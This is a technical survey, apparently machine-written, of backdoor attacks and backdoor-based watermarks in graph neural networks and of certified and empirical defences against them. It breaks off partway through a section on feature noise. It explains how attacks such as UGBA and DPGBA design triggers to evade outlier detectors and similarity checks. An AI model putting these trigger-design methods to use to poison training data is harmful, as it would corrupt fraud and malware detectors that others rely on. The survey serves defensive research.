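# Defences against backdoor attacks and watermarks in graph neural networks

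## How triggers and watermarks are built into graph neural networks

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for network data, such as accounts linked by friendships, papers linked by citations, or payments linked by flows of money. Its uses include detecting fraud, fake accounts and malware, so some people have a reason to want it to fail.

An attacker who tampers with the training of a GNN can plant a *backdoor* in it. The model then works normally unless its input contains a particular pattern, the *trigger*, which makes it return an answer the attacker chose. A model's owner can plant the same kind of hidden response as a *watermark*, which helps show that a suspicious model is a copy.

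Researchers had studied backdoors extensively in image classifiers before they turned to graphs. In an image, the trigger can be a small patch of pixels in a fixed corner. A graph has no such fixed position because its nodes have no particular order. Its information lies partly in the features of each node and partly in the connections between nodes, and a trigger can use either. A defence that cleans up node features may therefore not stop a trigger in the connections. Whether it does depends on how the GNN combines features and connections.

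### Graphs and message passing

The adjacency matrix $A$ of a graph records its edges, with $A_{ij}$ equal to 1 if nodes $i$ and $j$ share an edge and 0 otherwise. Each node also has a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes it, and these vectors are the rows of the feature matrix $X$. PubMed, a citation graph used repeatedly in the tests, has 19,717 nodes with 500 features each. Some graphs come without features. In its experiments, *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2021) used each node's degree (its number of neighbours) as its feature, so changing the edges usually changed the features as well.

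A GNN turns these two matrices into predictions by *message passing*: layer by layer, it recomputes each node's representation by combining it with the representations of the node's neighbours. The graph convolutional network (GCN), a standard design, does this with a weighted sum. Pan and Chen (2026), in *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, write the matrix of weights as $\bar{A} = D^{-1/2}(A+I)D^{-1/2}$, and one GCN layer is then

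$$H^{(k+1)} = \sigma\left(\bar{A}\,H^{(k)}\,W^{(k)}\right), \qquad H^{(0)} = X.$$

Row $v$ of $H^{(k)}$ is the representation of node $v$ after $k$ layers. The identity matrix $I$ joins every node to itself, so that its own features stay in the mix. $D$ is a diagonal matrix whose entry $d_v$ is the number of $v$'s neighbours plus one. Training sets the weights $W^{(k)}$, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero. For a single node the same layer reads

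$$h_v^{(k+1)} = \sigma\left(\sum_{u \in N(v)\cup\{v\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_v d_u}}\; h_u^{(k)}\,W^{(k)}\right),$$

where $N(v)$ is the set of $v$'s neighbours.

With a single edge, an attacker can give an invented node more weight than the target node itself. Suppose the target has three neighbours, each of which also has three, so that every $d$ equals 4. The target's own features and those of each neighbour then enter the sum with weight 1/4. The attacker invents three nodes, joins them all to one another, and links one of them to the target. The target's $d$ rises to 5 and the linked node has $d=4$, so the linked node's features enter with weight $1/\sqrt{20}$, or about 0.22, while the weight of the target's own features drops to 0.20. With a second layer, the features of the other two invented nodes also reach the target. If the target had started with a hundred such neighbours, the linked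 node would be one of 102 contributions, including the target's own features, and the others would outweigh it much more easily.

How the model uses the final node representations depends on the task. In *node classification*, it labels individual nodes, such as accounts as fake or genuine. In *graph classification*, it pools all the node representations into a single vector and labels the whole graph, which might be a molecule, or a user together with everyone that user follows. In *link prediction*, it estimates whether two nodes should have an edge between them. The survey *Graph Neural Backdoor* (2024) sorts known attacks into the same three categories. Link prediction has been studied less, but backdoor attacks extend to it easily. In *Effective backdoor attack on graph neural networks in link prediction tasks* (2024), the trigger is a single new node whose features are rare elsewhere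 in the graph. The attacker connects it to both nodes of an unlinked pair, and the backdoored model predicts a link between the two.

### The backdoor, step by step

Most of the published attacks follow the same procedure.

1. The attacker chooses a small number of training examples to poison.
2. The attacker attaches the trigger to each of them.
3. The attacker gives each of them the label of the *target class*, the answer that triggered inputs are to receive.
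4. Somebody trains a GNN on the data, in good faith and in the ordinary way.
5. Once the model is in use, the attacker attaches the trigger to a new input, and the model assigns it to the target class.

Nothing about the fourth step has to be unusual. Write $f_\theta$ for the model with parameters $\theta$, $\ell$ for the loss that measures its errors, $\tilde{v}_j$ for a node with the trigger attached and $y_t$ for the target class. Ordinary training on the poisoned data then solves

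$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{clean}} \ell\big(f_\theta(v_i),\, y_i\big) \;+ \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{poisoned}} \ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde{v}_j),\, y_t\big).$$

The poisoned examples share little except the trigger, so the easiest way for the model to make the second sum small is to learn to predict $y_t$ when the trigger is present.

Zhang and colleagues checked that poisoning the training data and attaching the trigger at test time both matter, using graphs built around Twitter users. A model with no backdoor misclassified 19% of the graphs from the other class as the target class. The figure was 28% when the attacker only poisoned the training data, 24% when the attacker only attached the trigger to a clean model's inputs, and 82% when the attacker did both.

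**What the trigger changes.** A *structural trigger* takes its effect from added or changed nodes and edges. A *feature trigger* rewrites some features of existing nodes and leaves the edges as they were. *Neighboring Backdoor Attacks on Graph Convolutional Network* (2022) gives a compact way to write the commonest structural kind, in which the attacker injects new nodes:

$$A' = \begin{bmatrix} A & C^{\top} \\ C & B \end{bmatrix}, \qquad X' = \begin{bmatrix} X \\ F \end{bmatrix}.$$

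Here $B$ holds the edges among the injected nodes, $C$ the edges that connect them to the original graph, and $F$ their features. A feature trigger injects no nodes, so it has no $B$ or $C$ and only overwrites entries of $X$.

Pan and Chen work out what either kind does to a target node. They leave out the learned weights and the non-linear function, so that $L$ layers of message passing amount to $\bar{A}^L X$, and write $\pi_{vu}$ for the weight with which the features $x_u$ of node $u$ end up in the representation of node $v$. If the attack changes these weights to $\pi'_{vu}$ and the features by $\Delta x_u$, the representation of $v$ moves by

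$$\Delta h_v = \sum_u \left(\pi'_{vu} - \pi_{vu}\right) x_u \;+\; \sum_u \pi'_{vu}\,\Delta x_u .$$

The first sum is the effect of changed connections, and the second is the effect of changed features. The first sum is zero for a trigger that changes only features. If a trigger only rewires existing edges, the second sum is zero, and a defence that perturbs or repairs features does not directly change $\pi'$, which caused the damage.

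Injected nodes fall between the two kinds. Their weight is zero before the attack and positive afterwards, so they count in the first sum, but they deliver their own features, the rows of $F$, through their new edges. A defence that looks only at features may therefore catch such a trigger if the attacker chose $F$ carelessly. Much of the later work on these attacks has gone into choosing $F$ more carefully. Other attacks mix the two kinds. For example, *Graph Neural Backdoor* describes one that starts from node features and then adjusts the edges to make the infected graph smoother.

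The usual setting is a *gray-box* attack, in which the attacker has the training graph, including its features, edges and labels, but does not know the design or parameters of the GNN that someone will train on it. An attacker who needs a model to tune the trigger against trains a substitute, called a *surrogate*. The attacker can poison only a limited number of examples, with triggers of limited size, and can attach triggers to test inputs later. *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2023) argues that this setting is realistic for a social network, because an attacker can supply false labels through user reports and attach a trigger by linking a few fake accounts to a real one. In the paper's tests, as in most on node classification, the target nodes are absent from the training graph, like users who sign up after the model is deployed.

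The defender's position varies more from paper to paper. Pan and Chen give the defender only the poisoned training graph, from which it must train a sound model without knowing which nodes are poisoned, the target class, or the type of attack. Other defenders start from a trained model or act only at prediction time. Results from one of these positions do not automatically carry over to another.

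**How to score an attack.** Two numbers appear in nearly every test. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class. For $m$ triggered inputs $\tilde{G}_1, \dots, \tilde{G}_m$,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\left[f(\tilde{G}_i) = y_t\right],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Zhang and colleagues build this set only from inputs whose true label is something other than the target class. *Clean accuracy* is the share of test inputs without a trigger that the model labels correctly. (Zhang and colleagues call this "backdoor accuracy" when the model is a poisoned one, and keep "clean accuracy" for a model that never met any poison. Dai and colleagues, among others, use the one name for both.) The attacker wants a high ASR with clean accuracy almost untouched, because a defender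 with a few trustworthy test examples would notice a model that had become bad at its job. The defender wants a low ASR, again with clean accuracy intact, and the second condition is there for a reason: anyone can remove a backdoor by ruining the model.

An ASR also means little without a baseline. On Zhang and colleagues' Bitcoin transaction dataset, which has only two classes, the full attack reached an ASR of 78%. A model with no backdoor put 40% of the same graphs into the target class without the trigger and 51% with it. A defence that cut the ASR to 45% there would have removed practically the whole backdoor, even though 45% looks high on its own.

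The third step of the procedure can expose the attack because it gives poisoned examples labels that do not fit them. A *clean-label attack* avoids this by poisoning only examples that already belong to the target class. *Stealthy Yet Effective* (2025) applied this change to existing attacks on graph classification and found that the poisoned graphs became harder to tell from normal ones under every method, but the success rate fell notably. The model can learn the correct label from the examples' ordinary features, so it relies less on the trigger.

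### Five attacks that recur in the tests

**SBA**, the subgraph-based attack of Zhang and colleagues, was the first backdoor attack on GNNs and targets graph classification. It picks some of a graph's nodes at random and replaces the connections among them with a random subgraph. By default, the trigger had a fifth as many nodes as the average graph, and the attacker poisoned 5% of the training graphs. On Twitter, the ASR was 0.82, and accuracy on clean graphs fell from 0.71 to 0.69. The ASR was still 0.81 when the attacker drew a new random subgraph for each graph instead of using one fixed pattern. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the random subgraphs were similar enough for the model to treat them alike. If so, a defender cannot rely on searching for one exact subgraph.

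Tests on node classification use the same name for a rather different attack. *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) describes this version as generating a random subgraph of new nodes, with random features, as the trigger. The attack is weak unless the attacker can poison many nodes. On OGB-arxiv, a citation graph of 169,343 papers, Dai and colleagues measured an ASR of 0.08% for one variant with 80 poisoned nodes and 85.9% with 2,400. Elsewhere, the same paper gives 70.8% for 2,400 poisoned nodes, so there is reason for some caution about even the undefended rates.

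**GTA**, from *Graph Backdoor* (2020), replaces the random subgraph with a generated one. A small model called the trigger generator produces the edges and features of a trigger tailored to each input. The attacker trains the generator almost entirely to make the attack succeed. In the original work, the attacker also had more power than is now usual, supplying a tampered pre-trained model that the victim then built on. Later tests on node classification mostly use just the generator, to poison training data. GTA is far stronger than SBA for the same number of poisoned nodes, but its trigger nodes tend to look nothing like the nodes around them.

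**UGBA**, by Dai and colleagues, aims to make the trigger's edges less conspicuous. In most real graphs, similar nodes link to each other (*homophily*), so an edge between two very dissimilar nodes stands out. UGBA therefore requires every edge of the trigger, including the one that attaches it to the target node, to join nodes whose features have a high cosine similarity. It also poisons nodes that are typical of their surroundings instead of random ones. With 160 poisoned nodes on OGB-arxiv, fewer than one in a thousand, and triggers of at most three nodes, UGBA reached an ASR of 96.6% averaged over three GNN designs, compared with 75.0% for GTA under the same conditions. Clean accuracy with UGBA was 64.1%, against 65.5% for models trained on the clean graph.

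**DPGBA** addresses a gap in that constraint. Cosine similarity compares the direction of two feature vectors and ignores their length, so multiplying one of them by ten doesn't change the similarity. Zhang and Dai (2024), in *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks*, found that UGBA's generator exploited this by producing trigger nodes with very large features, which are easy for a model to learn but also easy for an outlier detector to find. DPGBA adds an outlier detector to the attacker's training loop, so the generator has to produce features that pass for ordinary data. Without the very large features that made the earlier triggers so effective, the attack needs further components to help the victim model learn the association.

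**SPEAR** (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2025) changes a limited number of the target node's own features, without adding nodes or changing edges. Ding and colleagues reason that a small change to a few numbers is harder for a defender to find and remove than an added edge, which is discrete and visible. The attacker selects the features that matter most to predictions across the graph and tailors the change to each target's neighbourhood. Whether an attacker could do this in practice depends on the setting. Dai and colleagues had argued for injecting nodes because attackers do not control the attributes of existing ones, but someone disguising their own account controls its attributes at least in part. SPEAR also lets its user declare some features off limits, such as a credit record.

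The table compares the five on OGB-arxiv. The middle column gives Pan and Chen's measurements of the cosine similarity between each node's features and the combined features of its neighbours. For clean nodes, the average was about 0.83 (0.81 on the graph poisoned by SPEAR). The last column gives the ASR that Ding and colleagues report without any defence.

| Attack | What it changes | Similarity of trigger nodes to their neighbours | ASR, no defence |
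|---|---|---|---|
| SBA | rewires existing nodes, or adds nodes with random features | not measured | 47.5% |
| GTA | adds nodes generated for each input | −0.10 | 75.0% |
| UGBA | adds generated nodes that resemble the target node | 0.80 | 97.4% |
| DPGBA | adds generated nodes that resemble ordinary data | 0.09 | 94.7% |
| SPEAR | alters some features of the target node | 0.09 (the altered node itself) | not in this comparison |

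A DPGBA trigger node would look normal somewhere in the graph but is unlike the node it is attached to, whereas a UGBA trigger node fits in with its neighbours but can be detected by its size. Each attack evades the detector its designers had in mind, but a different detector can find it. Pan and Chen offer a proof that any effective attack must lower the similarity between neighbouring nodes on average. Their measurements suggest that the drop can be very small. On Flickr, a graph of images, the nodes that SPEAR altered averaged 0.310, compared with 0.320 for clean nodes.

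The last column also needs caution, because Dai and colleagues got 11.3% with the same variant of SBA on the same dataset, while Ding and colleagues reported 47.5%. The two papers' results for GTA are nearly identical.

### The same mechanism in an owner's hands

Training a good GNN takes data, computing power and skilled people, but a rival can obtain a copy through a leak inside the company or by querying the model until an imitation behaves the same way. In *Watermarking Graph Neural Networks based on Backdoor Attacks*, Xu, Koffas and colleagues (2021) proposed detecting such copies by putting a backdoor in the original model. The owner adds a secret pattern to some training examples, gives them a label chosen in advance and trains the model on the result. To test a suspicious service later, the owner sends it inputs containing the pattern and checks whether it returns the chosen label,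 which requires no access to the model's internals.

The share of these secret queries that come back with the expected label is the *watermark accuracy*, and apart from the name it is an attack success rate. It has the same problem with baselines, because an innocent model will also give the expected label some of the time. Xu and colleagues therefore use a statistical test to ask whether the suspect's answers differ from those of models without the watermark. They report verification with up to 99% accuracy, at a cost of less than one percentage point of clean accuracy. Their pattern can be structural or a matter of features, depending on the task. (A watermark in a graph *dataset* serves another purpose: it marks the data, so that their owner can tell whether somebody trained on them, while a model watermark marks the trained model.)

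Removing a backdoor can therefore be the same operation as removing a watermark of this type. Both can be done by making a trained GNN lose the association between an odd pattern and a label. A bank might do this to remove a backdoor from a model it bought from a stranger, and a thief might do it to destroy the owner's evidence. The model's weights contain no record of who planted the association or why. So Xu and colleagues tested their watermark against four defences designed for backdoors and counted its survival as a success, although a researcher working on defences would count the same result as a failure.

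Defences against backdoors are only partly usable against watermarks. Many of them work on poisoned training data, before any model exists, but a thief who takes a finished model never handles that data. The thief can only alter the model, train an imitation of it, or screen the queries that reach it. The owner does not have to hide the marked examples from anyone during training, and so can use patterns that would be too conspicuous for a data-poisoning attacker. However, the owner must still get the verification queries past the suspect, who may well be running a filter.

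## Random subsampling and voting with guarantees

In the first paper on GNN backdoors, Zhang and colleagues tested two defences against their own attack. One was to find the trigger directly. Their triggers tend to be dense, so they ran a dense-subgraph detector on the triggered graphs and gave it the trigger's size in advance. It found the trigger in 13% of the Bitcoin graphs, 5% of the Twitter graphs and 2% of the graphs in COLLAB, a dataset of researchers' collaboration networks. Deleting the subgraphs it detected left the ASR at 71% or more on all three datasets and reduced clean accuracy by 11 to 17 percentage points.

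Their other defence, *randomized subsampling*, classifies many random parts of a graph and takes the majority vote, without trying to find the trigger. Its attraction is a *certificate*, a proof that a prediction cannot change if an attacker alters the input or the training data by no more than a stated amount. Zhang and colleagues expected *adaptive attacks*, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, to defeat detectors eventually. A certificate also holds against these attacks if they stay within the stated amount.

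### Voting over random parts of a graph

A graph with $n$ nodes has $d = n(n-1)/2$ pairs of nodes, each with its own entry in the adjacency matrix. The defence keeps $k$ of these entries at random and sets the others to 0, which deletes most of the edges. It recomputes any features that depend on the edges, such as node degrees, and the GNN classifies the resulting graph. The defence repeats this many times and predicts the label with the most votes. By default, Zhang and colleagues kept 10% of the entries and drew 100 samples per graph.

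A GNN that has trained only on whole graphs copes badly with such sparse remnants. On Twitter, which has two classes of nearly equal size, the backdoored model's accuracy after voting was 43%, worse than a coin toss, and the ASR was 97%. Without any defence the ASR had been 82%, so the vote made matters worse. Zhang and colleagues therefore subsampled the training graphs as well. This brought accuracy back to 69%, the same as without the defence, and cut the ASR to 35%. A model with no backdoor puts 24% of these triggered graphs into the target class anyway, so most of the backdoor's effect had gone. (These figures come from the paper's tables. Its text gives a smaller benefit: a fall of 39 points in the ASR, at a cost of two points of accuracy.)

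The trigger in that test had 13 nodes, a fifth of the average Twitter graph. With a 19-node trigger, the vote lowered the ASR by less than one percentage point. Keeping more of the entries raised clean accuracy, but it also raised the ASR because larger samples contain more of the trigger.

### How much a vote can prove

Suppose a trigger changes $t$ of the $d$ entries. A sample that keeps none of the changed entries is identical with and without the trigger, so the GNN must give it the same label both times. The probability of drawing such a sample is

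$$q = \binom{d-t}{k} \Big/ \binom{d}{k}.$$

Only the remaining share of samples, $1-q$, can change their votes. In the worst case, all of these voted for the winning class $a$ before the attack and all of them vote for the runner-up $b$ afterwards. The share $p_a$ then falls by $1-q$ while $p_b$ rises by the same amount, so the prediction is safe if

$$p_a - p_b > 2(1-q).$$

Zhang and colleagues assume that every vote not for $a$ went to $b$, rather than estimating $p_b$ separately. The condition then becomes $p_a > 1.5 - q$.

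The defender can prove a guarantee only if the GNN is given very little of each graph. For example, a graph of 30 nodes has $d = 435$ entries. A trigger that completely connects four nodes with no edges among them adds six edges, so $t = 6$. Keeping $k = 22$ entries, about 5%, gives $q \approx 0.73$ and a required margin of about 0.54, so with two classes the winner needs about 77% of the votes. Keeping 44 entries, the default 10%, raises the required margin to 0.95. Keeping $k = 87$, a fifth of the entries, lowers $q$ to 0.26 and raises the required margin to 1.48, which is impossible because a unanimous vote has a margin of 1.

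The formula also limits what Zhang and colleagues could have certified. No margin is large enough unless $q$ is above 0.5. With 10% of the entries kept, $q$ is at most $0.9^t$, which drops below 0.5 at the seventh change. Six changes cover a trigger on four nodes, whatever the size of the graph. In practice the limit was lower, because the defender has to estimate $p_a$ from the samples. At their chosen confidence level of 99.9%, 100 unanimous votes show only that $p_a$ is at least 0.933, which is enough for a trigger on three nodes.

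Their results fit this. They report certified trigger sizes rather than certified accuracy, and on Twitter every test graph had a certified size below 10% of the average number of nodes, or about six nodes. The trigger they were defending against had 13 nodes, so the certificates don't cover it, and the fall in ASR to 35% is an empirical result against one attack.

The certificate covers the trigger that the attacker attaches at test time, but not the poisoned training data, because it compares the answers of one trained model, which may already contain the backdoor. Even so, the backdoor is of no use to the attacker if the trigger cannot change the answer and the vote is accurate on clean graphs. The proof counts changed connections among existing nodes, and the graphs in these tests had no features except degrees. The proof does not cover triggers that inject new nodes or rewrite independent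 node features.

This experiment is now mostly of historical interest. Later authors replaced the random samples with fixed partitions, extended the proofs to training data and to node features, and used random edge dropping to detect poisoned nodes instead of outvoting them. Someone who has stolen a model can use the same kind of vote to answer the owner's watermark queries.

### Fixed partitions in place of random samples

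One changed entry can appear in many random samples. Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* by dividing each graph into subgraphs that share no edges. Their method, PGNNCert, is designed to defend against poisoned training data.

Li and colleagues use a hash function, which turns any string of characters into a fixed but arbitrary-looking number. The hash assigns every edge of every training graph to one of $S$ numbered fragments, based only on the index numbers of the edge's two nodes. All the fragments numbered 1 form one training set, all those numbered 2 form another, and so on. A separate GNN is trained on each set. To classify a new graph, they split it with the same hash, give each fragment to the GNN with the matching number, and count the votes. Since each edge's assignment doesn't depend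 on any other edge, an attacker who adds or deletes one edge changes only one training set.

Changing one voter can take a vote from the winner $a$ and hand it to the runner-up $b$, which narrows the gap by two. If the two classes have $n_a$ and $n_b$ votes, the prediction therefore stands as long as the number of altered voters is at most

$$P = \left\lfloor \frac{n_a - n_b - \mathbb{1}[a > b]}{2} \right\rfloor.$$

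The last term deals with ties, which go to the class with the lower number. Suppose 30 voters split 22 to 8 for $a$. Seven altered voters could produce a tie at 15 each, so the guarantee covers seven changes if $a$ has the lower number and six otherwise. Even a unanimous vote certifies no more than 15 changes. Unlike the guarantee of Zhang and colleagues, this one needs no estimate from samples and holds with certainty.

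How many voters a change can alter depends on how the hash divides the graph. If it assigns each edge separately, an injected node with five edges can alter up to five voters. Li and colleagues therefore offer a second version, which treats each edge as two directed edges and puts all those leaving a node into the same fragment. An injected node then alters only one voter, however many edges it has, as does an existing node with rewritten features. However, in node classification, changing a single edge between existing nodes can now alter two voters.

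By default, PGNNCert uses 50 voters for node classification and 60 for graph classification, so it can certify at most 25 and 30 changes respectively. On PROTEINS, a dataset of protein structure graphs, however, the version that divides single edges classified 74% of test graphs correctly, but only 52% with a guarantee against five changed edges, 26% against ten and none against 15. Bagging, an older voting certificate, had a similar accuracy without a guarantee, but only 21% with a guarantee against five changed edges and zero against ten.

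Plain accuracy usually falls only slightly. On the citation graph Cora-ML it fell from 73% with an ordinary GCN to 68%, and on PubMed from 86% to 83% or 85%, depending on the version. The largest drop was on AIDS, a set of small molecular graphs, from 99% to 88%. These graphs average only 16 edges, so dividing a typical one into 60 fragments leaves at least 44 without an edge. PGNNCert removes isolated nodes in graph classification, so the voters for those fragments have to classify an empty graph. Computation grows in proportion to the number of voters, both in training and in use, although the GNNs can be trained in parallel.

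PGNNCert covers added and deleted edges, injected and deleted nodes, and changed features in the training data, but not changed labels. Every fragment of a training graph gets that graph's label, so a single false label affects all the voting classifiers. Most of the backdoor attacks described earlier put false labels on their poisoned examples, so the guarantee does not apply to them. It could apply to a clean-label attack, but only to the changes in the training data, because the proof also assumes that the test input stays the same. An edge changed at test time would also land in only one fragment, so it looks possible to count training and test changes against the same limit, but the published theorem does not do this.

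Li and colleagues also tested the method beyond its guarantee with Metattack, which tries to lower a model's overall accuracy. With 40 changes to Cora-ML, accuracy fell only from 67.5% to 66.1%, although at 25 changes the certificate covered just 58.8% of the test nodes. The method evidently withstands that attack better than its guarantee implies. The comparison did not include a backdoor attack, which is a harder test because its poisoned examples all train the model on the same association.

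### Partitioning the input of a model that is already backdoored

In federated learning, several parties train a shared model by each training on their own graphs and sending the resulting parameters to a server, which averages them. The parties don't share their data, so a participating bank, for example, cannot inspect the other banks' graphs for poison. Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Graph Learning and Certified Defenses*, built an attack for this setting in which a fifth of the participants plant triggers fitted to their own graphs. With four-node triggers, the ASR ranged from 78% to 99% across six datasets, and further training on clean graphs usually lowered it only slightly.

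Their defence leaves the shared model unchanged and splits each test graph into 30 fragments. A hash divides the edges into 30 groups and the nodes into another 30. Each fragment keeps all the nodes, but only one group of edges and the features of one group of nodes, with all other features set to zero. The model classifies every fragment, and the majority label becomes the prediction. Each changed edge or feature vector affects exactly one fragment, so the bound is the same function of the vote gap as in PGNNCert. For example, a trigger on four existing nodes might change six edges and four feature vectors, which makes ten changes. No such trigger can alter the prediction if the vote was at least 26 to 4. Yang and colleagues also prove that no better bound can be derived without more information about the model.

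For the trigger of six edges alone, a partition into 30 requires a gap of 12 votes (13 if a tie would go to the runner-up), or a margin of at least 0.40. Random subsampling that kept a thirtieth of the entries would need a margin of about 0.37, so the partition has no advantage in the margin required. Its advantages are that its guarantee is certain after 30 predictions and that a single bound covers features as well as edges.

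On Bitcoin transactions, where ordinary accuracy was 73%, the vote was correct and provably safe from any 13 changes on 44% of clean test graphs. With 50 fragments, that figure was 58%. On MUTAG and PROTEINS, which contain small graphs, certified accuracy remained far below ordinary accuracy because the model had trained on whole graphs but had to classify fragments, the same problem as in Zhang and colleagues' work. Further training on fragments of the honest participants' graphs helped on the three datasets with small, sparse graphs, but lowered certified accuracy on the three with larger or denser ones.

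Yang and colleagues also report a "certified backdoor accuracy" of 0% on all six datasets, meaning that the vote gave the target label to none of the triggered graphs that had fooled the model. On triggered graphs that the model would have classified correctly without a trigger, the vote restored the right label in 92% to 100% of cases. These are good results, but "certified" means less here because the accompanying theorem only states when the vote on a given triggered graph will return the target label, which anyone can check by counting the votes. The 0% was measured against one attack, whose trigger generator had not trained against the vote. An attacker who knew the hash might look for triggers that still work in fragments. Only the guarantee for clean graphs rules out such triggers, and only up to the certified number of changes.

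### Clustering before the vote

*GraphProt* (2025) is for a defender with even less access, who can only send graphs to an online graph classifier and read its answers. The defence first tries to remove suspicious nodes. One clustering method splits the graph's nodes into two groups by their connections, and another does so by their features. The defence treats the smaller group from each method as anomalous and deletes the nodes that are in both. It then draws several small subgraphs from what remains, sends them to the model and takes the majority vote.

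There are three ways to draw the subgraphs. The simplest picks nodes at random. The second clusters the connections again and takes one node from each cluster, so that every part of the graph is represented. The third also blanks out a random share of the feature values. The paper reports that the method lowers attack success about as well as defences with access to the model's internals, with a marginal loss of clean accuracy.

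The proofs apply only to the variant that picks nodes at random, and they assume that it picks them from the original graph, before any filtering. This assumption matters because the clustering uses the whole graph. A few added nodes can shift the boundary between two clusters, so the filter might delete different ordinary nodes once the trigger is there. The filtered graphs with and without the trigger would then differ by more than the trigger, and the argument about samples that miss the trigger would no longer hold.

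For the variant they do cover, the proofs allow a wide range of triggers. One theorem deals with injected nodes and another with changes to the edges and features of $r$ existing nodes. The second follows the reasoning above, with nodes in place of matrix entries. If each subgraph is built by drawing $s$ times with replacement from $n$ nodes, it misses all $r$ altered nodes with probability $(1 - r/n)^s$. This probability must exceed one half for any vote to be safe. For a trigger on four nodes in a graph of 30, $s$ can be at most four. A model will often misclassify a molecule or a fraudster's network if it sees only four of the nodes, so a guarantee for triggers of this size is likely to reduce accuracy substantially on small graphs.

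### Certificates for poisoned features

All the guarantees so far limit how many things an attacker can change, but not by how much. They are useless if the attacker can alter every labelled node, even slightly. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) instead limits the size of each change. The attacker controls the features of certain nodes and can move each feature vector by at most a distance $\delta$, but cannot change the edges or labels.

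To prove anything about poisoned training data, one has to know what the model would have learned from every possible version of it. For ordinary neural networks that is hopeless, but very wide ones behave more simply. Their training follows a fixed function, the *neural tangent kernel*, which measures how strongly learning from one node affects the output for another. With the loss function that Gosch and colleagues use, an infinitely wide GNN makes the same predictions as a support vector machine, a much older kind of classifier. For a test node $v$ and two classes, its output is

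$$f(v) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i\,\alpha_i\,Q_{vi},$$

and the sign of the output gives the class. Here $m$ is the number of labelled nodes, $y_i$ is the label of node $i$ (plus or minus 1), $Q_{vi}$ is the kernel value for the two nodes and $\alpha_i$ is the weight that training gives to node $i$.

Poisoned features change the kernel values, and these in turn change the weights. The certificate follows both effects:

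1. From the limit $\delta$, it derives a lowest and a highest possible value for every entry of the kernel.
2. It replaces the training process with a set of equations and inequalities that the trained weights must satisfy. Some of these are either-or conditions, which need variables that can only be 0 or 1.
3. It replaces each product $\alpha_i Q_{vi}$ with a new variable that can lie anywhere between the product's lowest and highest values, which makes the whole problem linear.
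4. A solver then searches for the values that push the output furthest towards the other class. If even these do not change its sign, no permitted attack can change the prediction.

The result is a *mixed-integer linear program*, a type of optimisation problem for which good commercial solvers exist. Step 3 gives the attacker slightly more freedom than a real one would have, so the method may fail to certify a node that is safe. For an infinitely wide network, it never certifies an unsafe node. For a finite network, this guarantee holds with a probability that approaches 1 as the width grows.

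This certificate can cover a backdoor attack that both poisons features during training and changes the features of the test node, as a feature trigger such as SPEAR does. The guarantee applies only if the attack leaves the labels correct and keeps every change within $\delta$. It does not cover structural triggers, because the proof assumes that the connections are fixed.

Gosch and colleagues compared GNNs with a plain neural network that ignores the edges, and let the attacker poison the features of every labelled node. All the GNNs had higher certified accuracy than the plain network, probably because averaging over neighbours dilutes the poison. GIN and GraphSAGE, the two designs that sum neighbours' features without averaging them, had the lowest certified accuracy of the GNNs across the tests. In artificial graphs where the attacker could poison only unlabelled nodes, denser connections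 raised certified accuracy when the attacker's changes were small but lowered it sharply when they were large.

The certificate is hard to scale. The problem has $(m+1)^2 + 5m$ variables, and the $2m$ that can only be 0 or 1 largely determine how long the solver takes. The two-class tests on real graphs used ten labelled nodes per class, which gives 541 variables, 40 of them binary. A thousand labelled nodes would mean about a million variables, 2,000 of them binary, and the solver must solve a separate problem for each test node. The certificate also becomes less exact as $\delta$ grows, with a widening gap between what it can prove and what the strongest attack in the tests could do.

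### What the guarantees cover and what they cost

| Certificate | Changes it covers | Where the changes occur | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, randomized subsampling | edges among existing nodes | test graph | 100 predictions per graph, training on subsampled graphs |
| Li and colleagues, PGNNCert | edges, nodes and features, but not labels | training data | 50 or 60 GNNs to train and run, accuracy usually down by 5 points or less |
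| Yang and colleagues, federated defence | edges and features | test graph | 30 predictions per graph, low certified accuracy on some small graphs |
| *GraphProt*, random variant without the filter | edges, nodes and features | test graph | one query per subgraph, very small subgraphs |
| Gosch and colleagues | features, within a distance $\delta$ | training data, or training data and test node | one optimisation problem per test node, few labelled nodes |

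All four voting methods can withstand a structural trigger, because they break up the graph's connections along with the rest of the data, but they are limited by the trigger's size. A UGBA trigger has at most three nodes, so the attacker makes few enough changes at test time for these proofs to cover. However, the three methods that protect test inputs handle only graph classification, while UGBA attacks single nodes in one large graph.

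The same small trigger appears in the training data once for every poisoned example. UGBA poisoned 160 nodes of OGB-arxiv, which required between 160 and 480 injected nodes, while PGNNCert with 50 voters can certify a prediction against at most 25 changes. Certifying against even 160 changes would require at least 320 voters in complete agreement, each trained on about 1/320 of the edges, and every voter would still be trained on UGBA's false labels.

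## Feature noise and adversarial training against structural triggers

Voting defences with provable guarantees do not yet protect a single node in a large graph from a trigger like UGBA's, so researchers have also tried defences without guarantees. The least demanding is to add random noise to node features to try to disrupt the trigger. In *Link-Backdoor*, Zheng, Xiong and colleagues (2022) tested this against their own attack on link prediction and found that it made little difference.

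### Noise on the trigger's features

Link-Backdoor makes a model predict a link between two unlinked nodes. The attacker injects two new nodes and may add up to five edges among the four nodes, which is every possible edge except the target link. The edges start out random. The attacker then computes gradients from a trained link predictor, which estimate how its output would change if a given edge or feature changed. The attacker uses these gradients to optimise the trigger by adding or removing edges and rewriting the new nodes' features.

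Zheng and colleagues used a variational graph autoencoder (VGAE) for the defence test. A two-layer GCN turns each node into a vector, and the inner product of two vectors scores the link between their nodes. At prediction time, they randomly modified 10% of the injected nodes' features and did not change any edges.

| Dataset | ASR with VGAE, no defence | Fall in ASR with feature noise |
|---|---|---|
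| Cora | 83.2% | 5.46 points |
| Citeseer | 89.6% | 7.81 points |
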